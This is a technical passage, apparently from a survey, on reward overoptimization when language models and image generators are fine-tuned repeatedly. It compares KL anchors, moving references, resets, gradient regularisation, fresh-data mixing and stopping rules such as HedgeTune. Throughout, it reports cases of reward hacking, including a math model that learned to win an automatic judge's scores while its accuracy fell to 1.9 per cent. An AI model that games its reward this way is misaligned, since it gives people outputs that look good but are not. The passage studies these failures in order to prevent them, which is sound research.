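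Tilting itself adds to the concentration. *SIFR* (2026) describes repeatedly fine-tuning image generators, weighting each image by its reward. T exact rounds multiply an image's probability by its reward to the power T, and variety collapses. The paper adds that positive weights never explicitly lower the probability of bad samples. An exact fit lowers it anyway, since probabilities sum to one, but a partially trained network may not.

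Omitting a tenth of the target's probability adds only 0.105 nats to the reverse KL but makes the forward KL infinite. If a reverse-KL fit omitted a tenth in each of 20 rounds, with little tilt in between, the final model would cover about 12 per cent of the original distribution. Fitting with forward KL protects against such omissions only for outputs in the sample, and a model with limited capacity may cover those outputs by also producing text that is unlikely under the target.

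Adding old samples also has different effects under forward and reverse KL. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove, for their two-part mixture, that mixing a fixed share of old samples into forward-KL training makes the best model keep that share of old behaviour. With reverse KL, old samples leave the ideal solution unchanged if the trainer reweights them correctly, but they help rare behaviour appear in the batch. Without them, behaviour that makes up 1 per cent of the model's samples is missing from 53 per cent of batches of 64.

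Potaptchik and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on ImageReward, an automatic score of human preference, and directly measured the diversity of its images with DreamSim, where higher values mean more diversity. The comparison method, adjoint matching, uses the gradient of the reward.

| Model | Intended tilt λ | ImageReward | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.19 | 0.385 |
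| Adjoint matching | 1 | 0.22 | 0.383 |
| Tilt Matching | 1 | 0.45 | 0.338 |
| Adjoint matching | 100 | 0.79 | 0.336 |

The exact tilt at λ = 1 is unique, so at least one of the two methods missed it, probably by about as much as the reward gain. Tilt Matching lost almost as much diversity as adjoint matching at λ = 100 but gained less than half as much reward. At equal diversity, adjoint matching did better on the training reward, though Potaptchik and colleagues call their Tilt Matching result competitive because it needed no reward multiplier or other tuning.

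### Choosing the step

The right η depends on the spread of the rewards, which changes during training. One solution is to fix how far the model may move in a round, say ρ nats from π_t, and solve for the step. Relative entropy policy search, a robot-learning method from 2010, works this way, and TRPO imposes a similar limit. The largest expected reward within the limit comes from the exponential tilt with

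$$\eta_t=\arg\min_{\eta>0}\ \frac{\rho+\log Z_t(\eta)}{\eta},\qquad Z_t(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^{\eta r}]$$

The trainer can estimate Z_t from replies it has already scored, so finding the step size is a one-dimensional search that takes little compute. For a Gaussian reward, the step size is η = √(2ρ)/s and the effective share of samples is exp(−2ρ). This share is 96 per cent when the limit ρ is 0.02 nats and, as before, 78 per cent when it is 0.125 nats.

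*Trust Region Constrained Measure Transport in Path Space for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Blessing, Berner and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to random processes such as those in diffusion models. Given a chosen final target, it proves that each round moves part of the way there by an exponential tilt. Every round but the last uses the full allowance, and the steps are nearly equal in Fisher–Rao distance (a measure of how distinguishable two distributions are), at about √(2ρ) each. A Gaussian run to a total tilt λ therefore takes about λs/√(2ρ) rounds, or 20 for λs = 4 and ρ = 0.02. In image fine-tuning, the paper reports results comparable to adjoint matching with significantly fewer simulations.

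The choice of target matters because limiting the divergence in each round doesn't limit it over the whole run. In the Gaussian case, the divergence from π_0 after T rounds is T²ρ. The step also grows as the model collapses onto its top-scoring outputs and the variance of the rewards falls. In the three-output example with ρ = 0.02, the step is about 0.33 at the turning point and 0.48 at λ = 6. By λ = 9, the bad output C has 98.8 per cent of the probability. Even an infinite tilt would then move the model by only 0.012 nats, which is less than ρ, so the rule no longer limits the step.

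A developer can instead choose the largest η that keeps the effective share above some level, such as 80 per cent. This requires only the scores, but in small batches the estimated share can be far too high. With 16 replies, the estimate can't fall below 1/16, or about 6 per cent, even when the true share is one in ten million. Rewards also vary more widely on some prompts than on others, so a step that suits the average prompt may be far too large for some. Pooling the scores across prompts doesn't fix this, because the pooled spread also reflects how much the prompts differ in difficulty.

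Potaptchik and colleagues suggest adjusting the step with a different effective sample size, one that compares the trained model with its intended target and so includes fitting errors. They warn that it is expensive for their generators, whose output probabilities are hard to compute. Language models provide those probabilities directly. For replies drawn from π_T, the weights are

$$w(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{\pi_T(y)}$$

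Equal weights within a prompt mean that the model matches the exact tilt on the replies it produces. The test is hard to pass for long replies because small errors accumulate. Independent errors of 0.05 nats per token over 400 tokens add up to a standard deviation of 1 nat, which reduces the effective share to 37 per cent. The test misses outputs that training has eliminated, because π_T never draws them. To find those, a developer can save high-scoring replies from π_0 and check how much probability π_T still gives them.

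## Fixed and moving references

Each round of iterated distillation measures its KL penalty from the latest model, so with exact updates the cumulative tilt keeps growing. A developer can instead penalise distance from the fixed starting model, let the reference follow the model more slowly, or mix other data into each round.

### A penalty toward the starting model

Let each round maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

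The two penalties together put weight 1/η + β on log π, and the same algebra as for a single penalty gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\eta\beta}}\;\pi_0(y)^{\frac{\eta\beta}{1+\eta\beta}}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta\,r(y)}{1+\eta\beta}\Big)$$

Yang and colleagues use this update in WIND, with a win rate in place of r. If π_t is π_0 tilted by λ_t, the next model is also a tilt of π_0, with

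$$\lambda_{t+1}=\frac{\lambda_t+\eta}{1+\eta\beta},\qquad \lambda_t=\frac1\beta\Big[1-(1+\eta\beta)^{-t}\Big]$$

The tilt starts at zero and approaches 1/β, and each round divides the remaining distance by 1 + ηβ. With η = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the first round adds 0.48, the tenth adds 0.31, and the tilt never exceeds 10.

Two convergence theorems cover this update. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) studies a bonus for randomness, which is the same as a KL penalty toward the uniform distribution. For a single decision, the paper proves that the largest error in any log-probability shrinks by a constant factor each round. Its step size is η/(1 + ηβ) in the notation used here, which makes that factor 1/(1 + ηβ). The paper also extends the geometric rate to long sequential tasks and shows that errors in estimating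 the rewards stop the convergence at a distance proportional to their size.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, call the anchor a magnet and the method magnetic mirror descent. They designed it for two-player games, where each player's rewards depend on the other's policy. In these games, the KL divergence from the solution to the current policy shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ per round, provided η is at most β/L², where L measures how strongly the rewards respond to changes in policy. A fixed reward has L = 0, so any step size works, and the divergence can shrink faster than the bound guarantees. For a Gaussian reward, the divergence is proportional to the square of the remaining tilt, so it shrinks by a factor of (1 + ηβ)² each round.

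The geometric rate for the anchored method and the D/λ bound for the unanchored method describe convergence to different things. The anchored method converges quickly to a policy whose proxy reward can still be βD below that of the comparator. Reducing that gap to ε requires β of about ε/D, and the anchored method then takes on the order of D/(ηε) rounds, times a logarithm. The unanchored method needs D/(ηε) rounds for the same guarantee. Cen and colleagues get the same 1/ε dependence, up to the logarithm, when they convert their result back to the original reward at a general step size.

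### The same models at a different speed

The anchored method converges to π_0 tilted by 1/β. An unanchored run passes through the same model when its cumulative tilt reaches 1/β. With exact updates, the anchor therefore caps the tilt but gives no better trade-off between proxy and true reward than stopping the unanchored run at that point. Gao and colleagues found much the same in their PPO experiments, where a KL penalty acted like early stopping.

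In the example where output C is rare, bad and overrated, the turning point is at λ = 2.84, so β must be at least 0.35 to keep the model from passing it. The table uses steps of η = 0.5.

| Anchor strength β | Limiting tilt 1/β | Rounds to reach 95% of the limit | True reward in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 14 | 0.40 |
| 0.352 | 2.84 | 19 | 0.485 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 26 | 0.26 |
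| 0.1 | 10 | 62 | −0.99 |

A weak anchor barely helps. At β = 0.1, the model passes the turning point in round 7 instead of round 6 and eventually produces almost only C. Choosing β well requires the same knowledge as choosing when to stop, since both amount to choosing λ. The anchor's practical advantages are that a well-chosen β makes extra rounds harmless and that old fitting errors fade.

Lowering β during training raises the cap. For a fixed reward, the recursion shows that the tilt follows 1/β upward if β falls slowly enough. For games, *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent when the magnet changes or its strength declines.

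### References that move

Many training runs use a reference that follows the model at a distance. Suppose the reference has tilt μ_t, and each round produces the exact tilt of the reference by η. The developer then moves the reference a fraction κ of the way toward the new model, averaging log-probabilities:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\mu_t+\eta,\qquad \mu_{t+1}=(1-\kappa)\mu_t+\kappa\lambda_{t+1}=\mu_t+\kappa\eta$$

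The reference's tilt grows by κη per round, and the model's tilt stays η ahead of it. At κ = 0 the reference is fixed and the model's tilt never exceeds η. At κ = 1 the developer copies the model into the reference every round, so the tilt again grows by the full η per round. Values of κ between 0 and 1 slow the growth but don't bound it. With η = 0.5 and κ = 0.02, the model in the example reaches the turning point after about 235 rounds instead of six.

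A reference that moves 2 per cent of the way towards the current model each step gains as much tilt, on average, as one that the trainer replaces every 50 steps. This may explain why the reward rose equally fast with both references in the J-BOND experiments, but it doesn't explain why the moving average kept the model closer to π_0.

In practice, moving averages combine network weights, not log-probabilities. The two methods agree for a softmax with one parameter per reply, but only approximately for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues make the same qualification and reach the same qualitative conclusion that averaging slows the growth of the tilt but doesn't stop it unless something also keeps the model near its starting point.

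Combining a moving reference with a fixed anchor gives

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\frac{\mu_t+\eta}{1+\eta\beta}$$

with the same rule for μ. The limit is again 1/β, whatever the value of κ. The reference's speed then affects only how soon the model gets there.

### Both kinds of reference in an image generator

Zhu and colleagues use this combination to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their ratio-matching loss uses a slow moving average as its reference. A separate, faster moving average generates the training images, so they still come from a model close to the current one.

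Their fixed anchor is the pretrained model with classifier-free guidance, a sampling technique that exaggerates the effect of the prompt. The unguided model is considerably weaker, so anchoring to it would pull the new model toward poor images. They also multiply the anchor's strength by each image's raw reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This lets low-scoring images change freely while keeping high-scoring ones close to what the pretrained model would produce.

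Unlike a constant anchor, a reward-dependent one can improve the trade-off itself. Consider an idealised version in which the reward multiplies each output's contribution to the KL penalty. Where the reward is positive, the best policy multiplies an output's probability by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac1\beta-1-\frac{c}{\beta\,r(y)}\Big)$$

for a normalising constant c. For small β, c is positive, and this multiplier favours the very highest scores less than an exponential tilt does. In the three-output example, with rewards rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1, the true reward reaches 0.98 at β = 0.3, compared with a peak of 0.485 for the exponential tilt. It falls to 0.50 at β = 0.1, so the choice of strength still matters. The actual loss uses squared differences between the two models' denoising predictions, and how closely it follows this ideal is unclear.

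The experiments used two automatic rewards for training, GenEval and an OCR score for whether text in the picture is readable and correct. The table compares the results with those of two other methods. ImageReward and the aesthetics score were not training rewards, so a fall in either suggests reward hacking.

| Method | GenEval | ImageReward | Aesthetics | OCR | ImageReward | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
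| Starting model | 0.63 | 0.87 | 5.39 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 0.44 | 4.93 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.95 | 1.03 | 5.25 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 5.30 | 0.97 | −0.81 | 4.89 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 0.93 | 0.98 | 5.44 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 5.33 |

The two Flow-GRPO rows are the most informative about the anchor. Both runs reached 0.95 on GenEval, but the run without a KL penalty lost half its ImageReward score, while the run with one improved its score. This could hardly happen under exact tilting, because two tilts of the same model that reach the same proxy reward on each prompt are identical. Real training apparently also changes the model in ways that don't affect the reward, and a KL penalty limits those changes. So the result that anchoring is no better than stopping probably understates the value of an anchor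 in practice.

The comparison with DiffusionNFT, which also uses a moving reference, is harder to interpret. On the OCR task, DiffusionNFT optimised the reward further (0.97 against 0.92), so some of the damage may come from more tilt. Zhu and colleagues report an early checkpoint for DiffusionNFT because later ones showed worse hacking. On GenEval, the two methods reached nearly the same reward, and Zhu and colleagues' method did clearly better on ImageReward. But their model also learned from a guided anchor, while DiffusionNFT was trained without guidance, so part of the advantage could come from guidance rather than restraint.

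Their ablations are consistent with the recursion. A fast-moving reference raised the OCR reward sooner but made the divergence from the pretrained model large and unstable, and the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds. A stronger fixed anchor slowed training and generally produced better-looking images. The reward-dependent strength recovered some of the lost speed with little visible harm to the images. Adding it to DiffusionNFT also reduced the blank backgrounds.

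The published settings suggest that the anchor matters more than the slow reference. In the OCR run, each update at first moved the reference 75 per cent of the way to the model, but after about 150 of the 720 training steps it moved only 0.1 per cent of the way, which made the reference nearly a second fixed anchor. In the GenEval run, each update still moved the reference more than half of the way at the end, so the fixed anchor must have been the main limit on how far the model moved.

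Anchoring limits improvement when the proxy is good. In another experiment, the training reward combined three scores that predict human preference. DiffusionNFT beat the anchored method on the two held-out measures as well, scoring 1.46 against 1.35 on ImageReward and 6.04 against 5.70 on aesthetics.

### When resetting the reference improves quality

Ackermann and colleagues found that copying the current model into the reference can help a great deal, although accumulated tilt alone would suggest that it is risky. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each reply's score with the average of its group, to train language models to summarise Reddit posts. One version kept the starting model as the reference for the KL penalty, while the other replaced the reference with the current model every 200 steps. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the comparisons used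 to train the proxy reward model and also evaluated the final summaries against reference summaries.

Resets raised the win rate of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent. A Pythia model nearly three times as large reached only 68.5 per cent with a fixed penalty. Resets raised that larger model's win rate by 8 points and Qwen 2.5 0.5B's by 16 points, but made almost no difference with Qwen 2.5 1.5B (82.0 against 82.5 per cent).

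The strength of the fixed penalty does not seem to explain why it did worse than resets. By the unrolled recursion, resets with a penalty strength of 0.3 over seven periods have the same ideal policy as a fixed penalty of about 0.04. Ackermann and colleagues tried fixed penalties from 0.03 to 0.08 with Pythia 1B, and none matched the resets at any divergence from the starting model. They also kept π_0 as the reference and divided the penalty's initial strength by i in period i, which gave the same ideal policy as resets in every period. This did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets.

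These results show that two training procedures with the same ideal endpoint can produce models of very different quality. This is consistent with the algebra, which describes only the endpoint of exact optimisation. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the schedule's failure to the weakened penalty toward π_0, which lets the model drift, whereas a reset penalty keeps it near the good region it has just reached. This fits the Flow-GRPO result, where a KL penalty seemed to limit changes that weren't needed to raise the reward.

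The benefit did not carry over reliably to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results, and every run could stop early at a point chosen by its win rate on the training prompts. The table gives win rates in per cent for Qwen 2.5 models.

| Regularisation | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL to starting model | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
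| Resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

Resets beat the fixed penalty in one case out of three when the whole pipeline was repeated with new 1.5B starting models and reward models. Early stopping may have removed some of the advantage, since a method that only delays overoptimisation gains little when the methods it is compared with can be stopped at their best point.

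Resets didn't help direct preference optimisation on the summarisation task either, where the changes ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.8. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that this is because the method has no separate reward model to exploit.

### Flat optima and gradient regularisation

They explain the gains by arguing that training longer against each reference leads the model to a flatter optimum, where small changes to its parameters reduce the proxy reward only slightly. They argue that training that keeps the gradient small tends to end at flat optima, and that this flatness implies that outputs close to the ones the model produces get similar proxy scores. If similar outputs also have similar true rewards, then whenever two similar outputs get very different scores, the reward model must have misscored at least one of them, so avoiding such pairs removes one source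 of error.

The last step has a precise form. Suppose the true rewards of two outputs at most a distance δ apart differ by at most Lδ, and a share P of the pairs that the policy produces are within δ of each other but have proxy scores more than K apart. Write ς for the logistic function, which turns a difference in score into a predicted preference probability. The reward model's prediction loss then exceeds the smallest achievable loss by at least

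$$2\big(\varsigma(K)-\varsigma(L\delta)\big)^2P$$

With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the bound is 0.013 nats, while random guessing gives a loss of 0.69. Many sharp pairs guarantee a poor reward model, but a reward model without them can still be poor. As Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, one that steadily overrates a whole region of similar outputs would pass the test.

The proof's assumptions are also far from the setting of language models. It requires continuous outputs with Gaussian noise of fixed size, a smooth proxy reward and a meaningful distance between outputs. Two answers to a math problem that differ in one digit are close by most measures of distance, even if only one is correct.

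The experimental evidence is mostly correlational. After each reset, the gradient norm jumps, then falls together with the reward model's error on the current outputs and a measure of sharpness based on random parameter changes. The gradient norm keeps falling after the proxy reward has stopped rising, which would explain why longer periods between resets gave better results.

A gradient can also be small because the model has already collapsed. In the three-output example, with one softmax parameter per output, the gradient norm rises from 0.13 at the start to 0.30 at the turning point, then falls to 0.02 by λ = 9, when the model produces almost only C. So a rising norm could help detect hacking as it begins, but a low norm doesn't rule out that it has already happened.

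Ackermann and colleagues also penalise the gradient norm directly and drop the KL penalty altogether. Each update does the following:

1. Compute the policy gradient on a batch of replies.
2. Move the parameters a tiny distance along that gradient and compute it again on the same replies.
3. Use the difference between the two gradients to estimate which change in the parameters would shrink the gradient norm.
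4. Return to the original parameters and apply the policy gradient with this correction added.

Computing the second gradient adds little to the running time because generating replies takes most of that time. In one setup, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the correction lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds.

Gradient regularisation had the best result at every model size on AlpacaFarm. On school mathematics with a small language model as judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without regularisation learned to get high scores from the judge, but its real accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. Accuracy reached 55.5 per cent with a KL penalty and 67.8 per cent with gradient regularisation. The penalty may have been at a disadvantage, since its strength was taken from other experiments without tuning, while the learning rate for gradient regularisation was chosen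 from two options.

One result fits the theory poorly. In single-run tests with Pythia 1B on the summarisation task, gradient regularisation scored at most 58.4 per cent, compared with 62.2 per cent for the fixed KL penalty and 78.1 per cent for resets. If those runs are comparable with the main ones, resets must help in some way besides flattening the optimum.

### Resets in long runs, and averaged weights

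Resets first became popular as a fix for a different problem, in which the KL term comes to dominate the loss and shrinks the updates. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) noticed that this could happen in *Scaling Up RL*, where they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA. They used about 136,000 problems with automatically checkable answers and roughly 16,000 GPU-hours. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied the current model into the reference and cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients.

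The clearest evidence comes from the first of the eight training stages. Continuing that stage led to a sharp drop in performance on programming problems, while resetting the reference and the optimiser, with other settings unchanged, let validation scores keep rising. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new reference from that of clearing the optimiser. Later resets coincided with new data, more samples per prompt or changes to the reward, so the effect of resetting alone is unknown.

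The penalty coefficient β in these runs was only 0.0001. For a reward between 0 and 1, the limiting tilt would be 10,000, so the penalty did not meaningfully constrain the ideal policy even before the first reset. The penalty would rival the reward in the objective only if the estimated divergence reached thousands of nats. That is possible because the estimator includes the ratio of the reference's probability to the model's, which can occasionally be huge. Ackermann and colleagues argue that if an overly strong penalty were the main problem, a smaller β would solve it, but it did not in their summarisation runs.

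Accumulated tilt is also less dangerous when a program checks the answers, because the proxy reward is then nearly the same as the true reward. The remaining difference still showed in the third stage, when the model began repeating its answers without stopping and Liu and colleagues had to add a penalty for replies that failed to end properly.

Averaging weights can also pull a model back towards the starting model, π_0. In Elastic Reset (Noukhovitch et al., 2023), the trainer keeps a moving average of the model's weights. Every R steps, it replaces the model with this average and restarts the average from π_0. If averaging weights amounts to averaging tilts, this bounds the tilt, because each average retains a share (1 − κ)^R of π_0. Suppose each step adds η to the tilt and κ = 0.01. With R = 100, the share is 37 per cent and the tilt settles into a cycle between about 100η and 200η. With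 R = 1,000, the share is 0.004 per cent and the bound is too high to matter.

### Fresh data as an anchor

A developer can also keep the model near its origins by adding fresh examples to every round's training set. If a share ω comes from π_0 and the rest from the exact tilt of the current model, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)=\omega\,\pi_0(y)+(1-\omega)\,\frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta r(y)}}{Z_t}$$

Setting π_{t+1} = π_t gives the equilibrium:

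$$\pi(y)=\frac{\omega\,\pi_0(y)}{1-(1-\omega)\,e^{\eta r(y)}/Z}$$

For small steps, the multiplier on π_0 is proportional to 1/(c − r(y)). Huang, Yan and colleagues obtained the same form by swapping the arguments of the KL penalty. The same swap occurs here because fitting a model to samples from π_0 penalises KL(π_0‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_0).

The two anchors have very different effects on outputs with middling scores. In the three-output example, B's score is halfway between those of A and C. An exponential tilt gives B a multiplier equal to the geometric mean of A's and C's, while data mixing with small steps gives it the harmonic mean. The χ² penalty gives it the arithmetic mean, as long as A's probability doesn't fall to zero. So if the odds of C against A rise a hundredfold, the odds of B against A rise tenfold under the exponential tilt and less than twofold under data mixing.

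Data mixing is therefore a poor way to improve quality in this example. With η = 0.5 and half of each round's data fresh, the true reward settles at −0.04, below its starting value of 0.098. No combination of step size and fresh share gives an equilibrium true reward above 0.16, although the exponential tilt reaches 0.485 when it stops at the right point.

Mixing in fresh data preserves variety. If the fits are exact, every output keeps at least a share ω of its original probability however long training continues, so KL(π_0‖π) can't exceed log(1/ω), or 2.3 nats when a tenth of the data is fresh. Human-written data can also contain outputs that π_0 never produces and tilting can't create. Zhu and colleagues suggest mixing in real data for this reason, but don't test it. InstructGPT's developers similarly added a term for pretraining text to the PPO objective to prevent declines on standard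 language benchmarks.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* studies retraining on images that people select. It proves that with fresh data in every round, the average of exp(r) stays above its starting value by at least an amount proportional to s(1 − s)², where s is the synthetic share of the data. This lower bound is largest when a third of the data is synthetic and falls to zero as s approaches 1. The actual reward approaches its maximum as s approaches 1, so the bound is little help in choosing the mixture.

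The preferences of the people who select outputs may also change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model users whose tastes drift toward whatever the generator produces. If the model trains only on selected synthetic data, an output with a large enough early advantage eventually becomes the only one it produces, and users' tastes settle on that output too. With enough reference data, the model and the tastes converge to the same equilibrium from any starting point.

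The proof sets a strict limit on the synthetic share. It bounds how far one round of selection can magnify a difference between two models, and it guarantees convergence only if the synthetic share is below the reciprocal of that bound. This limit is about 0.7 per cent when users select as sharply as an η = 1 tilt, and it never exceeds one sixth. It is probably far stricter than necessary, since with a fixed reward and exact tilts the equilibrium above is unique for every positive ω. Wei and colleagues also choose the reference data, using linear programs to find the cheapest mixture that preserves a required level of diversity. This gives the developer control that a KL penalty toward π_0 lacks, because the reference data can include more of whatever selection tends to eliminate.

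Fresh data doesn't correct the signal used to select samples. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. Adding real images moved the output back toward the real mix of classes, but a limited number of them did not defend against malicious curators.

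## Deciding when to stop

With exact updates, tuning an anchor and choosing when to stop both amount to deciding how much cumulative tilt to allow. The covariance identity implies that training should ideally continue while the true reward V and the proxy reward r have positive covariance over the current model's outputs, and stop when the covariance reaches zero.

Reward-model scores alone cannot determine when to stop. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for any number of reward models. Each score is the true reward plus that model's error, so adding a function to the true reward and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. In the example with the rare, overrated output C, the scores 0, 1 and 2 fit a true reward of −1 for C, in which case training should stop at λ = 2.84, but they fit a true reward of 3 equally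 well, in which case more tilt always helps. A stopping rule therefore needs either labels (measurements of V on some outputs) or an assumption about the errors.

### Testing the covariance

To apply the rule directly, a developer draws outputs from the current model, scores them with r, labels them with V and computes the correlation, which has the same sign as the covariance. With n outputs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n. An observed correlation of 0.1 is therefore significant at the one-sided 95 per cent level once n reaches about 270. But if the true correlation is 0.1, the estimate falls below 0.1 half the time, so a test of that size misses it half the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes

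$$n=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{0.1}\right)^2\approx 620$$

Halving the correlation quadruples this number.

The relevant covariance is within each prompt, and subtracting each prompt's average uses up one observation per prompt. The test then needs about 1,240 outputs with two per prompt, or 710 with eight per prompt. Pooling outputs across prompts would need fewer outputs, but the covariance would then include differences between prompts. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 audit by Landesberg, on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, in which the pooled correlation between a judge and the labels badly overstated how well the judge chose among four replies to the same prompt.

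Random labelling errors with the same variance as V double the number of labels the test needs. Errors that the labeller shares with the reward model are worse. If a stronger language model supplies the labels and, like the reward model, overrates long answers, the measured covariance can stay positive after true quality has started to fall.

An alternative is to measure average quality before and after a round. For small steps, this takes 2/(ηs)² times as many labels on each of the two models as estimating the covariance does, where s is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. At ηs = 0.5, that is about 5,000 labels per model. But the direct comparison includes the effects of distillation errors, whereas the covariance only predicts the effect of an exact tilt.

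Repeating the test every round makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose a developer tests the covariance at the 5 per cent level each round and stops training when it is significantly negative. If the true covariance stayed at zero for 20 rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64 per cent. Correcting for 20 tests raises the number of outputs needed per test to about 1,330.

Training only while the covariance is significantly positive seems safer. If each test uses fresh outputs, a run whose model has passed its peak continues for one more round at most 5 per cent of the time and for two more at most 0.25 per cent of the time. However, this rule also stops some runs too early. With 620 outputs and a true correlation of 0.1, this happens in one test in five.

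The covariance is smallest near the peak, so the test is weakest when deciding whether to stop. If the peak is flat, stopping at slightly the wrong point loses little true reward. In the three-output example, the correlation drops to 0.1 at λ = 2.70, and stopping there instead of at λ = 2.84 loses only 0.003 of true reward.

The sample-size formula is less reliable when the covariance depends on a few rare outputs. If C starts at a probability of one in a million, 620 outputs drawn at the turning point contain about 608 Bs, eight As and four Cs, so the sign of the estimate depends on the dozen outputs that are not B.

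### HedgeTune

The HedgeTune algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues replaces repeated tests with a single calibration before deployment. For best-of-N, it works as follows:

1. Collect outputs of the starting model, each with a proxy score and a true score.
2. Convert each proxy score to its percentile u, between 0 and 1.
3. For a candidate N, compute the residual below, where Δu is the spacing between percentiles.
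4. Search for the N at which the residual is zero, by bisection or Newton's method, and round it to a whole number.

$$R(N)=\sum_i V(u_i)\Big(\frac1N+\ln u_i\Big)N u_i^{N-1}\,\Delta u$$

The residual R(N) estimates the slope of expected true reward as a function of N. Among best-of-N winners, the log-rank ln u averages −1/N, so the bracketed term is the log-rank minus its average. R(N) is therefore the covariance between V and the log-rank among the winners. This means HedgeTune applies the ideal rule with the log-rank in place of the reward.

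For soft best-of-N, the algorithm fixes N and looks for the tilt at which the average covariance within simulated sets of N replies is zero. Khalaf and colleagues warn that this version can be numerically unstable.

The first test of HedgeTune used a toy problem where the answer is known. The proxy score x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x). HedgeTune found the correct peak for best-of-N, where N = 12 and N = 13 tie for the highest expected true reward.

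A more realistic test of HedgeTune used 60,000 generated summaries of one Reddit post, with a reward model's scores as the true reward and a proxy that reversed the ranking among the top 5 to 20 per cent. The true reward rose and then fell, and HedgeTune found the peak. Even when the reversal covered only the top 5 per cent, soft selection with a tuned tilt beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10 per cent from around N = 50.

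The experiment with trained proxies had about 10 million gold scores available for calibration, or 12,600 per prompt. That is too many to collect from people, though a reward model can supply them.

Best-of-N results carry over easily to training with repeated best-of-2, because M exact rounds produce best-of-2^M. In the toy problem, four rounds give N = 16 and reach 98.5 per cent of the peak. For the exponential tilt, a developer can reweight the labelled outputs by exp(λr) and look for the λ at which the weighted covariance is zero.

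This works only for moderate tilts. With a Gaussian reward of standard deviation s, 12,600 replies are equivalent to about 230 equally weighted ones at λs = 2, but only about two at λs = 3. For stronger tilts, the developer has to label outputs from a later model. Those labels also correct for distillation errors up to that point, which a calibration on the starting model can't account for.

### Auditing the top scores

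Gui and colleagues propose checking the highest-scoring outputs and reducing N only if they look bad. With 32 labelled replies per prompt, the audit has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into two halves.
2. On one half, compare the accuracy of the four top-scoring replies to each prompt with the accuracy of all 32.
3. If the top four are less accurate, choose the N between 1 and 32 that gives the highest accuracy on that half. Otherwise keep N = 32.
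4. Measure the effect on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

Testing on separate prompts matters because the best N on one set of labels is partly luck.

Across all 65 combinations of task and reward model, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points over always using N = 32. Most combinations needed no cap. In the six coding combinations where the top-scoring answers were worse than average, the cap raised accuracy by 9.2 points. Soft selection with a tuned tilt gained the same amount, so the improvement came mainly from relying less on a bad ranking, not from the hard cap itself.

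Ordinary pairwise accuracy predicted these gains almost as well as the audit did, because the six failing reward models were inaccurate on outputs in general, not just on those they scored highest. They ranked a correct program above a wrong one only 39 to 54 per cent of the time. The audit should be more useful for a reward model that is accurate overall but inaccurate on the outputs it scores highest. Gui and colleagues produced such models in simulation but found none among these 65.

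Pairwise accuracy also has an exact meaning for rounds of training. In a random pair of outputs, the current model's average quality is the average over winners and losers, while an exact round of best-of-2 keeps only the winners. The round therefore changes average quality by

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[V(\text{winner})]-\mathbb{E}[V(\text{loser})]\big)$$

When answers are either right or wrong, this is positive exactly when the reward model scores the right answer higher in more than half of the mixed pairs, which contain one right and one wrong answer. The six coding cases fit this rule. The two reward models with accuracies just above 50 per cent did best at N = 2, and the four below 50 per cent did best with no selection. A developer can therefore measure pairwise accuracy on the current model's outputs before each round to help decide whether to continue. Distinguishing 55 per cent from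 50 with 80 per cent power takes about 620 mixed pairs.

An old audit of the reward model is a poor substitute for a new one, because distillation changes the model being trained every round and a good result on π_0 may not hold for π_t. The programs that Eurus-RM-7B scored in the top eighth were 13 points more accurate than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate than average when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five failing reward models also did well on some models' programs and badly on others'.

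### Rules that need no new labels

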